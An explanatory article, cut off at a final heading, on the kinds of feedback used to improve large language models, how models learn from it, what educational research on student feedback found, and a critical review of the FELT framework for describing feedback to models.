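# Feedback for improving large language models: its kinds, its design and how it is analysed

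## The kinds of feedback a language model can receive

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text. Developers improve them partly through feedback, which may be a score, a choice between two answers, a written comment, a corrected answer, an error message or an annoyed reply from a user. These forms differ considerably in how much they cost and how much a model can learn from them.

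### Language models and their training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* sets out:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

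The numbers inside the model that fix these probabilities are its weights, and training means adjusting them.

Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `return list(range(n))`. `range(n)` starts at 0 and stops before n, so for n = 5 the function returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The correct version is `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The two programs first differ right after `range(`, and a model may assign substantial probability to both. Say it writes the correct one in one try out of four.

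In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and each adjustment makes the actual next token a little more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and programming this way, but it also learns faulty programming. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and most training on feedback happens there.

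Much of the vocabulary of post-training comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things and learns from the scores it gets. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers, which for a language model is the model itself. The reward is a number that scores an answer, and training shifts the policy towards answers with higher rewards. The reward can come from a test, a person or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would judge the answer.

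### What counts as feedback, and who can give it

*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) draws on research on teaching to define feedback as any task-relevant information that a learner gets, from any source. This definition, which underlies the paper's FELT framework, is deliberately broad. It covers anything from a bare "fail" to a page of explanation, whether it comes from a teacher or a test script, and it includes feedback that is wrong.

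The simplest kind is a rating, a number or label on a single answer. Annotators, users, test scripts and other models can all rate an answer once it is finished. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. They rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had failed to follow the instruction. A strict tester would mark the counting program "fail", while a lenient contractor might give it a 4 because the code is short, runs, and returns the right number of numbers, but neither rating identifies the 0 as the error.

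A comparison requires at least two answers to the same request. Most comparisons are therefore made by annotators and model judges while developers are collecting training data, though a chat service can also show a user two answers and ask which is better. Borges and colleagues point out that ranking answer A above answer B reveals little about the quality of either, or about how to improve them. For example, the faulty program would rank above one that returns only the number n.

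A demonstration is a good answer from someone who can do the task, here `list(range(1, n + 1))`. Contractors wrote thousands of them for InstructGPT, and a stronger model can also supply them. Calling demonstrations feedback is slightly loose, because a person can write one before the model has attempted anything.

A correction, by contrast, starts from the model's own text. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a classification of feedback types, treats this direct reference to an observed attempt as the distinguishing feature of corrective feedback. Translators who edit machine output produce corrections, as do programmers who review code. In the counting program, a reviewer would replace `n` with `1, n + 1` and leave the rest alone. The edit shows where the fault was, whereas finding it from a new demonstration requires comparing the two programs.

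Anyone who can read an answer can write a critique of it, and so can a model. Critiques vary in how much detail they give. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used three levels of detail. For the counting program, these might be "That's wrong", "The list starts at 0", and "Start at 1 and go up to n, with `range(1, n + 1)`". The most detailed is nearly a correction. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place written feedback between scalar feedback and demonstrations, because it is more informative than a number and takes less work to produce than a full solution.

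Programs and tools return environment output, usually within seconds, both in everyday use and in training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the output includes the error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the last input the program received. The counting program runs without an error, so only a test that includes the expected list will catch its fault, with a report such as "input 5, expected 1 2 3 4 5, got 0 1 2 3 4".

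Finally, once a model is in use, people react to its answers in their next few messages without being asked to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort these reactions into repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praising the answer. A user of the counting program might ask "why is there a 0 in it?", send the request again, or say thanks without having run the code.

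Users' follow-up remarks can also reflect personal preferences. One study gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, which is no reason to give everybody vegan recipes. The study used a model to pick out the remarks that should apply to all users with the same question, and the model kept 47.9 percent of the remarks.

### Four ways of taking feedback in

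A critique affects a model only when someone uses it to change the model's weights or puts it in the model's context. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan et al., 2023), a survey of feedback for text-generating systems, distinguishes three ways of training on feedback: imitation, prediction of the feedback, and reinforcement learning. The survey separately covers methods that leave the weights unchanged, the main one being revision in context.

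In imitation, developers collect answers that earned good feedback, or demonstrations and corrections, and train the model to make them more probable. Training reduces −log P(y | x), where x is the request and y is the good answer. Initial training uses the same procedure, but imitation applies it to better text. If the model writes the counting function four times and one version passes the test, the developers keep that version and discard the other three. Fernandes and colleagues consider this the drawback because the discarded answers may also have held useful information.

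Another option is to train the model to predict the feedback. Given the request x and the faulty program y, training raises the probability of the feedback f, here the critique "the list starts at 0", by minimising −log P(f | x, y). This method can learn from failed attempts and use feedback in any format. The ability to predict feedback can also be useful later. Google's dialogue model LaMDA learned to predict annotators' labels for the quality and safety of its replies, and the system then dropped candidate replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold.

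Reinforcement learning uses a numerical score for each answer, and training raises the probability of answers with high scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method. In the simple form that Hübotter and colleagues describe, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. For example, the model might make four attempts at the counting function, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one passes, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same adjustment, so the function's name and indentation get as much credit as the `1` that made the difference. If all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in roughly a third of such groups when each attempt has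 a one-in-four chance of passing.

A model can use feedback to revise an answer in context, without any training. The prompt contains the request, the first attempt and the feedback, and the model writes a new answer. How much the feedback helps depends on what the model could have fixed without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fixed the planted error in 42.7 percent of cases without feedback and 77.9 percent with it. The larger Gemini 3 Flash fixed it in 86.3 percent of cases without feedback and 95.6 percent with it.

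### Repairing an answer and changing the model

A model that fixes its program after a critique has not learned anything in the everyday sense. Suppose the critique "the list starts at 0" raises the chance of a correct program from one in four to nineteen in twenty. That higher figure is the probability given the request, the failed attempt and the critique. Given the request alone, the probability is still one in four, so the next user who asks for the function faces the same odds. Imitation and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, and therefore the probability given the request alone.

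Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference persistence and organise their survey of language feedback partly around it. Their example is a coding agent, a model that works through a software task in many steps. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises, which improves only that piece of work. If its developers later train the model on the successful and failed runs, the same error messages affect every future task. Memory is an in-between case. If the system stores the remark about counting from 0 and adds it to the prompt whenever a similar request arrives, the lesson lasts even though the model's weights have not changed.

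Training a model on revision does not necessarily improve its first attempts. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two-turn exchanges with feedback improved the second answer but did little for the first, which is usually the one a user wants. Methods that use written feedback to improve first attempts have to be designed more deliberately for that purpose.

### How much a label can carry

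*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats every act of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A rater chooses a number, a judge chooses one of two attempts, and an editor chooses one of all possible changes. A choice among N options therefore carries at most log₂ N bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

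| Label | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two answers, no ties | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | about 2.8 bits |
| Full ranking of four answers | 24 | about 4.6 bits |
| Full ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | about 18.5 bits |

Four answers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A ranking of four gives fewer than 6 bits, even though it settles six pairwise comparisons, because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C, so only 24 of the 64 combinations of results are consistent with a ranking.

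Labels usually carry less than the maximum because they are partly predictable. If the model writes the correct counting function one time in four, a pass-or-fail label yields about 0.81 bits on average. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because nearly every label is a predictable "fail". Even at a full bit per attempt, the totals are small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the example of a reinforcement learning run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which comes to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Text has no such low limit, since each additional token can add information.

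The bit count measures how many different messages a channel could deliver, whether or not the messages are true. Reviewing code by coin toss, for example, would deliver one bit per toss, but the result would be unrelated to the quality of the code. This evidence therefore doesn't show that developers should always prefer feedback with more bits.

Some labels are wrong or doubtful. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If both answers in a pair are equally likely to win, one contractor's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about what a colleague would have chosen, although the label takes one bit to record. Other labels are accurate but don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, if the only test for the counting function uses n = 0, the faulty program and the correct one both pass, because both return an empty list.

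Written feedback can mislead in subtler ways. Hübotter and colleagues show a case in which a user asks for all numbers from 1 to n, the model correctly writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback reads "Don't include n." The user may have meant something other than the literal request, or the remark may be a mistake. In either case, the model assigns lower probabilities to a few tokens of its program when the remark is added to its context.

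A learner may also be unable to use true information. A failed test may print pages of internal detail in which one line matters, and a weak model may not connect that line to the bracket after `range`. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on what solved tasks reveal about a new one, builds on this gap between the information delivered and the information a learner can use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found something similar with real users' remarks in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of the remarks, as well as whether they were positive or negative, helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer and more complex questions.

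Feedback that carries little information can also be effective. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning on a single pass-or-fail bit per attempt often brings large gains within a few hundred steps, while initial training, with information at every token, improves any particular skill far more slowly. Its proposed answer, which it labels speculative, is that most of the bits in ordinary text are irrelevant to the task, while the pass-or-fail bit is entirely about the task. That would also explain why the method depends on a strong starting model. A model that already writes the right counting function one time in four needs only a small adjustment, but one that has never seen Python will keep failing.

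## What research on students found about feedback

Psychologists have studied feedback to people for about a century. Feedback often improves performance, but in a substantial share of studies the people who got it did worse than those who got none. Early researchers followed Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, which holds that learners repeat responses with satisfying consequences and drop those with unpleasant ones. On that view, feedback is a kind of reward or punishment and should reliably improve what people do next.

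Suppose a pupil adds 3/4 and 1/8 and gets 4/12 by adding the numerators and denominators separately. The right answer is 7/8. A teacher could put a cross next to the answer, explain that fractions need the same denominator before they can be added, or remark that the pupil usually does better than this. All three are feedback, and much of the research tries to explain why their effects differ so much.

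### When feedback makes performance worse

The best-known evidence of harm is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, went through about 3,000 publications and kept 131. They required a control group, a measure of performance, at least ten participants, and feedback that the experimenters had not mixed with some other treatment. Many of the studies took place outside classrooms. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to an effect size:

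d = (average score with feedback − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If pupils with feedback average 74 points, pupils without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.4.

Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, across 607 effects and 23,663 observations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with feedback above about 66 percent of those without it. But about 38 percent of the effects were negative. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reports 470 effects from the same work, with an average of 0.38 and 32 percent negative. Small studies produce some negative results by chance, but Kluger and DeNisi concluded that neither chance nor the difference between good and bad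 news could account for this many. Their later article, *Feedback Interventions*, called feedback a double-edged sword.

Their explanation, feedback intervention theory, starts from the idea that people compare feedback with a goal. Someone who falls short can work harder, lower the goal, reject the feedback or give up. The choice depends on how clear the goal is, how committed the person is to it, and how likely success looks. The theory adds that feedback can direct a person's attention to the details of how to do the task, to the task as a whole, or to the self.

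For the pupil with the fractions, "rewrite 3/4 as 6/8" directs attention to the details. "You got six out of ten, and the target is eight" directs attention to the task as a whole, and may lead the pupil to try harder. "I expected better from you" directs it to the self, so the pupil may start worrying about the teacher's opinion and stop thinking about fractions. The theory predicts that feedback works less well as attention moves towards the self. Directing attention to the details can also do harm if the person already knows how to do the task.

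Hattie and Timperley reproduce some of the comparisons that bear on this:

| Property of the feedback or task | Average effect if present or high | Average effect if absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback describes change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Feedback is designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback praises performance on the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
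| Complexity of the task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Praise, discouragement and threats all plausibly draw attention to the self, and their effects are close to zero or negative. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the comparisons are between different studies, which will have differed in other ways too. Praise also contains very little information about the task, and Hattie and Timperley think this is why it has so little effect. If they are right, the explanation may not need to involve attention at all.

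A 1988 experiment by Ruth Butler, which Hattie and Timperley describe, helps to separate the two explanations. Students improved when they received only comments, but not when they received only marks or both comments and marks. A lack of information cannot explain why the students who received both did not improve, since they had comments too. It is more likely that the mark drew their attention away from the comments.

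Feedback intervention theory is so broad that hardly any result could refute it, a serious weakness that its authors acknowledged. They also wrote that the role of the task was poorly understood, and the near-zero effect of feedback on complex tasks is a good reason to agree.

### Models of how learners use feedback

Kluger and DeNisi came from organisational psychology and did not cite the models that education researchers had already built. *A Review of Feedback Models and Theories* (Lipnevich and Panadero, 2021) describes fourteen of the most prominent models from both fields. Raymond Kulhavy and William Stock's 1989 model treats feedback as information that a learner has to process. It separates verification, which tells the learner whether the answer is right, from elaboration, which is everything else in the message. A cross next to 4/12 is verification alone, while the remark about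 pieces of the same size is elaboration.

The model's central variable is how certain the learner is of the answer. The learner first compares the question with what they know and answers with some degree of confidence, then compares the feedback with what they remember of that first step, and finally sees the question again with altered knowledge. A pupil who was sure of a correct answer has little reason to study the feedback, but one who was just as sure of the wrong answer 4/12 is surprised and has good reason to read it.

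Kulhavy and Stock supported this with three earlier studies, in which students rated their confidence after each answer. They suggested adjusting the amount of elaboration to the learner's certainty. Edna Mory tried this in 1994, tailoring feedback to students' certainty and correctness. Students spent different amounts of time on the feedback, but the tailoring made no significant difference to what they learned, so time spent reading feedback is evidently a poor measure of learning.

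More elaborate feedback can lead to worse performance. In a 1985 experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues, which Hattie and Timperley also describe, students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Some then received only the correct answer. Others also received a discussion of the four wrong options, explanations drawn from the passage, or the relevant part of the passage. Students who received only the correct answer performed best later. The researchers suspected that discussing the wrong options had made them easier to remember, or that students had skimmed material that seemed irrelevant.

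Royce Sadler's 1989 paper is about work that nobody can simply mark right or wrong, such as an essay. Sadler used the management theorist Arkalgud Ramaprasad's definition of feedback as information about the gap between an actual level and a reference level, which is used to alter that gap. Sadler argued that feedback works only if students know the standard they are aiming for, compare their own work with it, and act to close the gap. Sadler used the term "dangling data" for teachers' comments that students cannot understand or use.

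Hattie and Timperley give an example of how feedback can go wrong. A teacher asks pupils to create mood in a story but comments on their spelling, presentation and length. The comments may all be accurate, but they don't help the pupils get closer to the goal.

Sadler wanted students eventually to judge their own work without the teacher's feedback. The pupil with the fractions, for example, could have noticed that 4/12 must be wrong, because adding something to 3/4 can't give a smaller number. Sadler argued on theoretical grounds that feedback requires the three conditions, and did not test this in an experiment.

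Hattie and Timperley turned the gap into three questions: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? They then distinguished four levels at which feedback can answer them. For the pupil with the fractions, the levels might look like this:

- Task: "The answer is 7/8."
- Process: "Find a common denominator before you add."
- Self-regulation: "Check whether your answer is bigger than the number you started with."
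- Self: "You're a clever girl."

Hattie and Timperley consider feedback about the self the least effective, and feedback about process and self-regulation powerful for deep understanding. Feedback about the task is the most common kind in classrooms. It can work well, especially when a pupil has misinterpreted something, but the benefit often does not carry over. They cite a 1998 study by Thompson in which students improved on the questions they had received feedback about but did not apply the feedback to other questions.

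Hattie and Timperley's four levels resemble Kluger and DeNisi's three, but the two models disagree about where feedback should direct attention. Kluger and DeNisi hold that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. Hattie and Timperley want teachers to move pupils from the task to the process and then to self-regulation, which is further from the task. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Hattie and Timperley put personal remarks in a separate category. Calling a pupil clever clearly invites them to think about themselves, whereas asking them to check an answer directs attention to how they work.

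The model is by far the most cited of the fourteen, but John Hattie later thought it had missed something. In a 2019 message to Lipnevich and Panadero, he wrote that feedback should be understood "more in terms of what is received as opposed to what is given."

Susanne Narciss modelled how learners process feedback, first with Katja Huth in 2004 and in more detail in 2008. The model was designed for computer tutoring and has two loops. In the external loop, a teacher or program compares the learner's work with a standard and sends a message. In the internal loop, learners assess their own work, compare that assessment with the message and decide what to change. The same message can therefore affect a pupil who is sure of an answer of 4/12 differently from one who guessed it.

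Narciss also produced the most detailed of these classifications. Feedback may have a cognitive, motivational or metacognitive function, the last of which concerns how learners monitor their own thinking. Its content has an evaluative part and an informative part, and its presentation can vary in timing, schedule and how far it adapts to the learner. Designers of tutoring software need this much detail, but it makes the model hard to test because researchers can vary only a few components at a time. Few of the studies that did so set out to test Narciss's model.

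### How large the average effect is

Hattie and Timperley also reported an average effect of 0.79, much larger than Kluger and DeNisi's. This placed feedback among the top five to ten of more than 100 influences on achievement, whose typical effect was 0.40. The thirteen rows in the accompanying table of meta-analyses have a plain average of about 0.53. Weighting the twelve rows that report a number of effects by that number gives about 0.45, so the 0.79 must have come from some other calculation.

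Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) revised Hattie's earlier analysis in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, going back to the individual studies behind 32 meta-analyses. The earlier analysis had averaged whole meta-analyses, so a small one counted as much as a large one, and a study could count twice if it appeared in two of them. They removed duplicates and studies from outside education. The new analysis covered 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants.

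The average was 0.55, and 17 percent of the effects were negative. The researchers then removed 35 extreme values, which reduced the average to 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.51). Some of those values were implausible. For example, an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward had reported an effect of 11.98 for a mathematics test, and nobody could work out how its author had calculated it.

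Wisniewski and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.79 mainly to the studies they left out. Their statistical model did not cause the drop, because the simpler model would have given an even lower average of 0.41.

Even 0.48 may be too high. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, almost the same as Kluger and DeNisi's average in 1996. Studies that only compared the same students before and after feedback averaged 0.63, but students can improve between two tests for many other reasons. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, probably because weak results are less likely to reach a journal.

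The spread between studies matters at least as much as the average. Wisniewski and colleagues measured it with a statistic called Q, which adds up the squared distances between each result and the average and gives precise studies more weight. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about 958 here. It was 5,771. The share of the variation beyond what chance would produce is

I² = (5,771 − 958) / 5,771 ≈ 0.83

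So about 83 percent of the variation reflects real differences between studies, in the feedback, the learners, the tasks or the methods. The type of feedback accounts for some of it:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
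| High-information: also covers how the learner works | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. The average effects do rise with the amount of information, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The three types of feedback cover only a third of the effects in the analysis, and the researchers classified the studies from their abstracts. The results for high-information feedback also vary widely, and Kulhavy's experiment with the multiple-choice questions is a counterexample. It seems safer to conclude that pupils benefit from learning why they went wrong and what to do next time, and that other information may not help them.

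Rewards and punishments look even worse when the outcome is motivation. Feedback had an average effect of 0.33 on motivation, but about a fifth of the effects were negative. Rewards or punishments that carried little information made up 86 percent of the interventions that produced negative effects.

### Averaging apples and oranges

Wisniewski and colleagues argue that researchers can legitimately pool varied studies to make a general statement, so long as they treat the average as a first step and then look for what makes the effects differ. Critics of meta-analysis often object that it combines studies too different to compare. Feedback research is easily open to this objection because it covers such varied people and tasks. The examples Wisniewski and colleagues give range from kindergarten children to university professors, and from learning a handstand to learning a foreign language.

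That is a reasonable defence of pooling, but the average is still a poor measure of how well "feedback" works, because it depends on which kinds researchers happened to study. On the figures in the table, a set of studies split evenly between rewards and corrective feedback would average 0.35. An even split between corrective and high-information feedback would average about 0.73, although the effect of each kind would be unchanged. A teacher therefore learns rather little from ranking feedback against homework or class size, as Hattie and Timperley did. Comparisons between kinds of feedback are more useful, even if they are less certain.

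Restricting the question to one kind of feedback reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Automated feedback and writing* (2023) pooled 20 studies in which software commented on students' writing and found an average effect of 0.55. Ignoring how well the students wrote beforehand would have raised this to 0.77. An earlier meta-analysis of the same kind of software had reported 0.86.

### What researchers mean by feedback

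Some of the disagreement about effects comes from disagreement about what feedback is. Lipnevich and Panadero chose their fourteen models from 67 candidates, which they found by writing to 38 specialists and consulting two earlier reviews. Four of the fourteen publications never define feedback. Nearly all the definitions in the others describe it as information. Seven include a gap between the learner's performance and a goal, and seven include different sources of feedback, such as a teacher, a classmate or a computer. Newer definitions tend to give the learner a more active role.

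The main dispute is over whether information counts as feedback if the student doesn't use it. David Carless and David Boud (2018) define feedback as a process in which learners make sense of information and use it to improve. Ramaprasad had also required that the information be used. Lipnevich and Panadero disagree. In their view, a student who reads the comments, decides that the grade is good enough and leaves the essay alone has still received feedback. In a companion review, *A review of feedback models and typologies* (Panadero and Lipnevich, 2022), they also worry that playing down the content of feedback might discourage teachers from writing good comments.

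The choice of definition also affects what a study can find. If information counts as feedback only once a learner has used it, the study leaves out ignored comments, and feedback looks more effective than it is. The definition that Borges and colleagues adopted for language models avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the information is used.

The companion review sorts feedback by content, function, presentation and source, and combines the fourteen models into one with five parts: the message, its implementation, the student, the context and the agents who give or receive feedback. It is debatable whether the field needed another model, since the existing ones have had little testing, and Lipnevich and Panadero themselves found no empirical evidence behind three of the fourteen. Researchers have more recently proposed observing what learners do between receiving a comment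 and acting on it. Panadero (2023), in *Toward a paradigm shift in feedback research*, recommends collecting several kinds of data on that process.

Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, divide a learner's response to feedback into stages. The learner has to notice the feedback, read it, make sense of it and accept it, and then decide whether to act. The pupil with the fractions might never turn the page over, might not know what "denominator" means, or might think the teacher is wrong. In each case the sum stays at 4/12, so the final score alone doesn't show which of these happened. They also suggest that motivation and working memory may determine whether a pupil takes the comment in, while using it may depend more on skill in the subject. They present this as a working model, and much of it remains to be tested.

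Another problem with final scores, according to Lipnevich and Panadero, is that most studies measure performance on the immediate task. To find out whether a pupil who corrected 4/12 has learned to add fractions, researchers have to set a new sum without the comment, and such studies cost more to run.

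## A framework for describing feedback to models

A mark alone and a full explanation affect students so differently that an average over all feedback is of little use. The same problem arises with language models. Researchers who write feedback for models have mostly relied on what Borges and colleagues call "intuitive guesses" about what will help, which makes it hard to compare results between papers. To address this, Borges and colleagues propose FELT (feedback, errors, learner and task), a framework that adapts the educational models of feedback to language models.

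The faulty counting program is a convenient test case: the model wrote `return list(range(n))` where `return list(range(1, n + 1))` was correct.

### The four components

The task component covers the task's difficulty, whether it has a finite set of correct answers, and what the prompts contain. One prompt sets the task and another delivers the feedback. The second prompt may require the model to follow the feedback or allow it to disregard a comment that seems useless.

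The learner component covers what the model has already learned and how it uses feedback, whether through imitation, prediction of the feedback, reinforcement learning or revision in context. These mechanisms cannot all use the same information. Imitation, for example, uses only good answers, so it cannot use the critique "the list starts at 0".

Errors differ in type and severity. The right information may be enough to correct a model that has guessed, but a systematic error, such as mixing British and American spelling, needs more insistent feedback. To illustrate severity, Borges and colleagues contrast calling Marie Curie a German philosopher with crediting her with one Nobel Prize when she won two. Type is harder to establish than severity. If a model writes one faulty counting program, for example, we can't tell whether it guessed without sampling several more attempts.

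The feedback component consists of content, timing and source. Education researchers disagree about whether feedback should come at once or after a delay, but a pause by itself makes no difference to a language model. Borges and colleagues therefore reinterpret delayed feedback as feedback the model receives after reflecting on its own answer. If the model writes a program, for example, developers could then use a single attempt to train it on both whether the program was right and whether the model's assessment of it was right. Borges and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this.

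Borges and colleagues drop source almost entirely as a separate property of feedback and treat it as part of the content. A pupil can see whether a comment comes from the teacher or a classmate, but a model has only the text in its prompt. "A senior developer says the list starts at 0" and "A beginner says the list starts at 0" are therefore two different prompts. This seems right for revision in context but less clearly right for training, where developers can give an expert's labels more weight than a beginner's without putting anything in the prompt.

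### What FELT leaves out

Borges and colleagues leave out motivation, emotion and self-regulation, which take up much of the educational literature, because they consider them inapplicable to current language models. They also omit the learner's sense of control over the task and independent openness to feedback. FELT therefore does not cover behaviour such as a student avoiding a hard problem for fear of looking incompetent.

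The exclusion is reasonable, but they do not apply it quite consistently. They propose studying how a model's uncertainty affects its receptiveness to feedback, which is close to the role of confidence in Kulhavy and Stock's model of students. One of their sample comments begins "Ha! That was a pitiful answer" and dares the model to do better. This would threaten a student's self-esteem, but FELT classifies it as a matter of style. Such a comment could change a model's next answer whether or not the model has anything like self-esteem, so it makes sense for the framework to include the comment without the psychology.

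### Content types and dimensions

FELT sorts the information in feedback into four content types:

| Content type | What it provides | Example for the counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Learner status | What the attempt got right or wrong | "The list starts at 0 and leaves out n." |
| Goal | The correct answer or an example solution | "`return list(range(1, n + 1))`" |
| Procedural | Instructions for the next attempt | "Give `range` a start of 1 and add 1 to its upper limit." |
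| Peripheral | Background on the task or its concepts | "In Python, `range(a, b)` includes a but not b." |

A single comment can combine several types. Ten dimensions then describe the form that the feedback takes:

| Dimension | What varies | Example for the counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | How closely the feedback examines the answer | "Inside the brackets, replace `n` with `1, n + 1`." |
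| Applicability of instructions | Whether there are instructions, and how directly the model can follow them | "Try your function on a small number first." |
| Answer coverage | How much of the answer the feedback addresses | "Making a list was right, but the range is wrong." |
| Target coverage | How much of the desired result it takes into account | "For n = 5, the last number should be 5." |
| Criteria | The standards it applies | "Easy to read, but incorrect." |
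| Information novelty | How much of it is new to the model | "Our project uses tuples, so return a tuple." |
| Purpose | Whether it improves the answer or clarifies the task | "'From 1 to n' includes both ends." |
| Style | The kind of language | "Could I trouble you to start at 1?" |
| Valence | Whether it is positive or negative | "Good choice to use `range`." |
| Mode | Text alone, or also images, sound or video | A screenshot of the output with the 0 circled |

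Information novelty is probably the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a list of what a model has learned. Borges and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the European Parliament election of June 2024. One model replies that the election took place after its training data ended. Feedback that Europeans voted for parties adds nothing, but feedback giving the number of seats each party won supplies the missing information. For the counting program, most models' training data will include thousands of examples of how `range` works, but a reminder may still help.

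### How earlier research looks when sorted

Borges and colleagues sorted 15 earlier papers by the type of content in their feedback. Thirteen used feedback about learner status, eight used procedural feedback, four used peripheral feedback and three used goal feedback. None of the 15 used all four types, and five used only feedback about learner status.

Borges and colleagues mainly object that researchers lump different types of feedback together, even within one paper. An instruction to write out the reasoning before the solution is procedural, while a remark that the answer should be relevant and easy to check is peripheral. A researcher who mixes the two and finds an improvement can't tell which caused it. Jason Weston's 2016 study of learning from dialogue, which covered ten forms of supervision, came closest to a systematic comparison, but Borges and colleagues object that several forms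 conveyed overlapping information.

The count for goal feedback is low partly because of how developers label their data. They routinely train models on correct answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, but usually call these answers demonstrations and treat them as training data. Borges and colleagues' 2023 preprint used nine finer categories and found a gap that seems more real. None of the earlier papers they classified had given models general advice on solving problems, such as breaking a task into steps.

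The published paper adds proposals for comparing the content types directly, giving reward models written feedback alongside the answer they score, and building models with and without a piece of prior knowledge to see how each responds to the same comment.

### What the first version tested

According to the preprint's abstract, the taxonomy allowed its authors to "empirically demonstrate the impact of different feedback types on revised generations". The evidence was a small case study in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote short, captivating summaries of 50 news articles about research at EPFL, the Swiss university where three of the four authors worked. GPT-4 then revised each summary after receiving one of two kinds of feedback. One was the university press office's own summary. The other was a fixed paragraph of advice to catch the reader's attention, state the problem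 and its importance, and say where to find the research.

One author scored all 150 summaries, 50 originals and 100 revisions. Both kinds of feedback raised the average score, and the general paragraph raised it more than the press office's summary did. The paragraph also made the language more promotional. A plain summary of a secure search engine for journalists became "Investigative journalism goes undercover", and words such as "groundbreaking" appeared more often. The press office's summaries tended to make the revisions more technical.

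This is weak evidence for FELT. GPT-4 never revised a summary without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt alone. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, models often repaired planted errors without feedback. The general paragraph also reads much like a marking scheme, which would give it an advantage with any judge who valued the same qualities.

A more basic problem is that neither kind of feedback responded to what GPT-4 had written. The press office's summary was a demonstration, and the paragraph gave improved instructions that could have gone into the original prompt. The case study suggests that different additions to a prompt produce different revisions, but it didn't compare comments on the model's mistakes.

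The result also fits the educational theory poorly. According to the preprint's appendix, a correct answer directly addresses the first of Hattie and Timperley's three questions (where the learner is going), while clarifying the task addresses none of them. On that basis, the press office's summaries should have won. Yet according to a footnote, the result is unsurprising because a correct answer has none of the characteristics of effective feedback.

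Borges and colleagues published FELT in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. By then they had dropped the case study, reduced the nine categories to the four content types, and removed the empirical claim from the abstract. They describe the published framework as "only theoretically grounded at the moment" and conjecture that all ten dimensions affect how models respond. This description is more accurate than the one in the preprint, which is the version people rely on when they cite FELT as an experimental finding.

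They add that if parts of the framework fail later tests, the failures may show where models differ from people. That could well be true, but it means that hardly any result would count against the framework as a whole. Kluger and DeNisi's theory has the same weakness. Individual dimensions can still fail, and later controlled experiments on wording and detail test them.

### Whether the dimensions are independent

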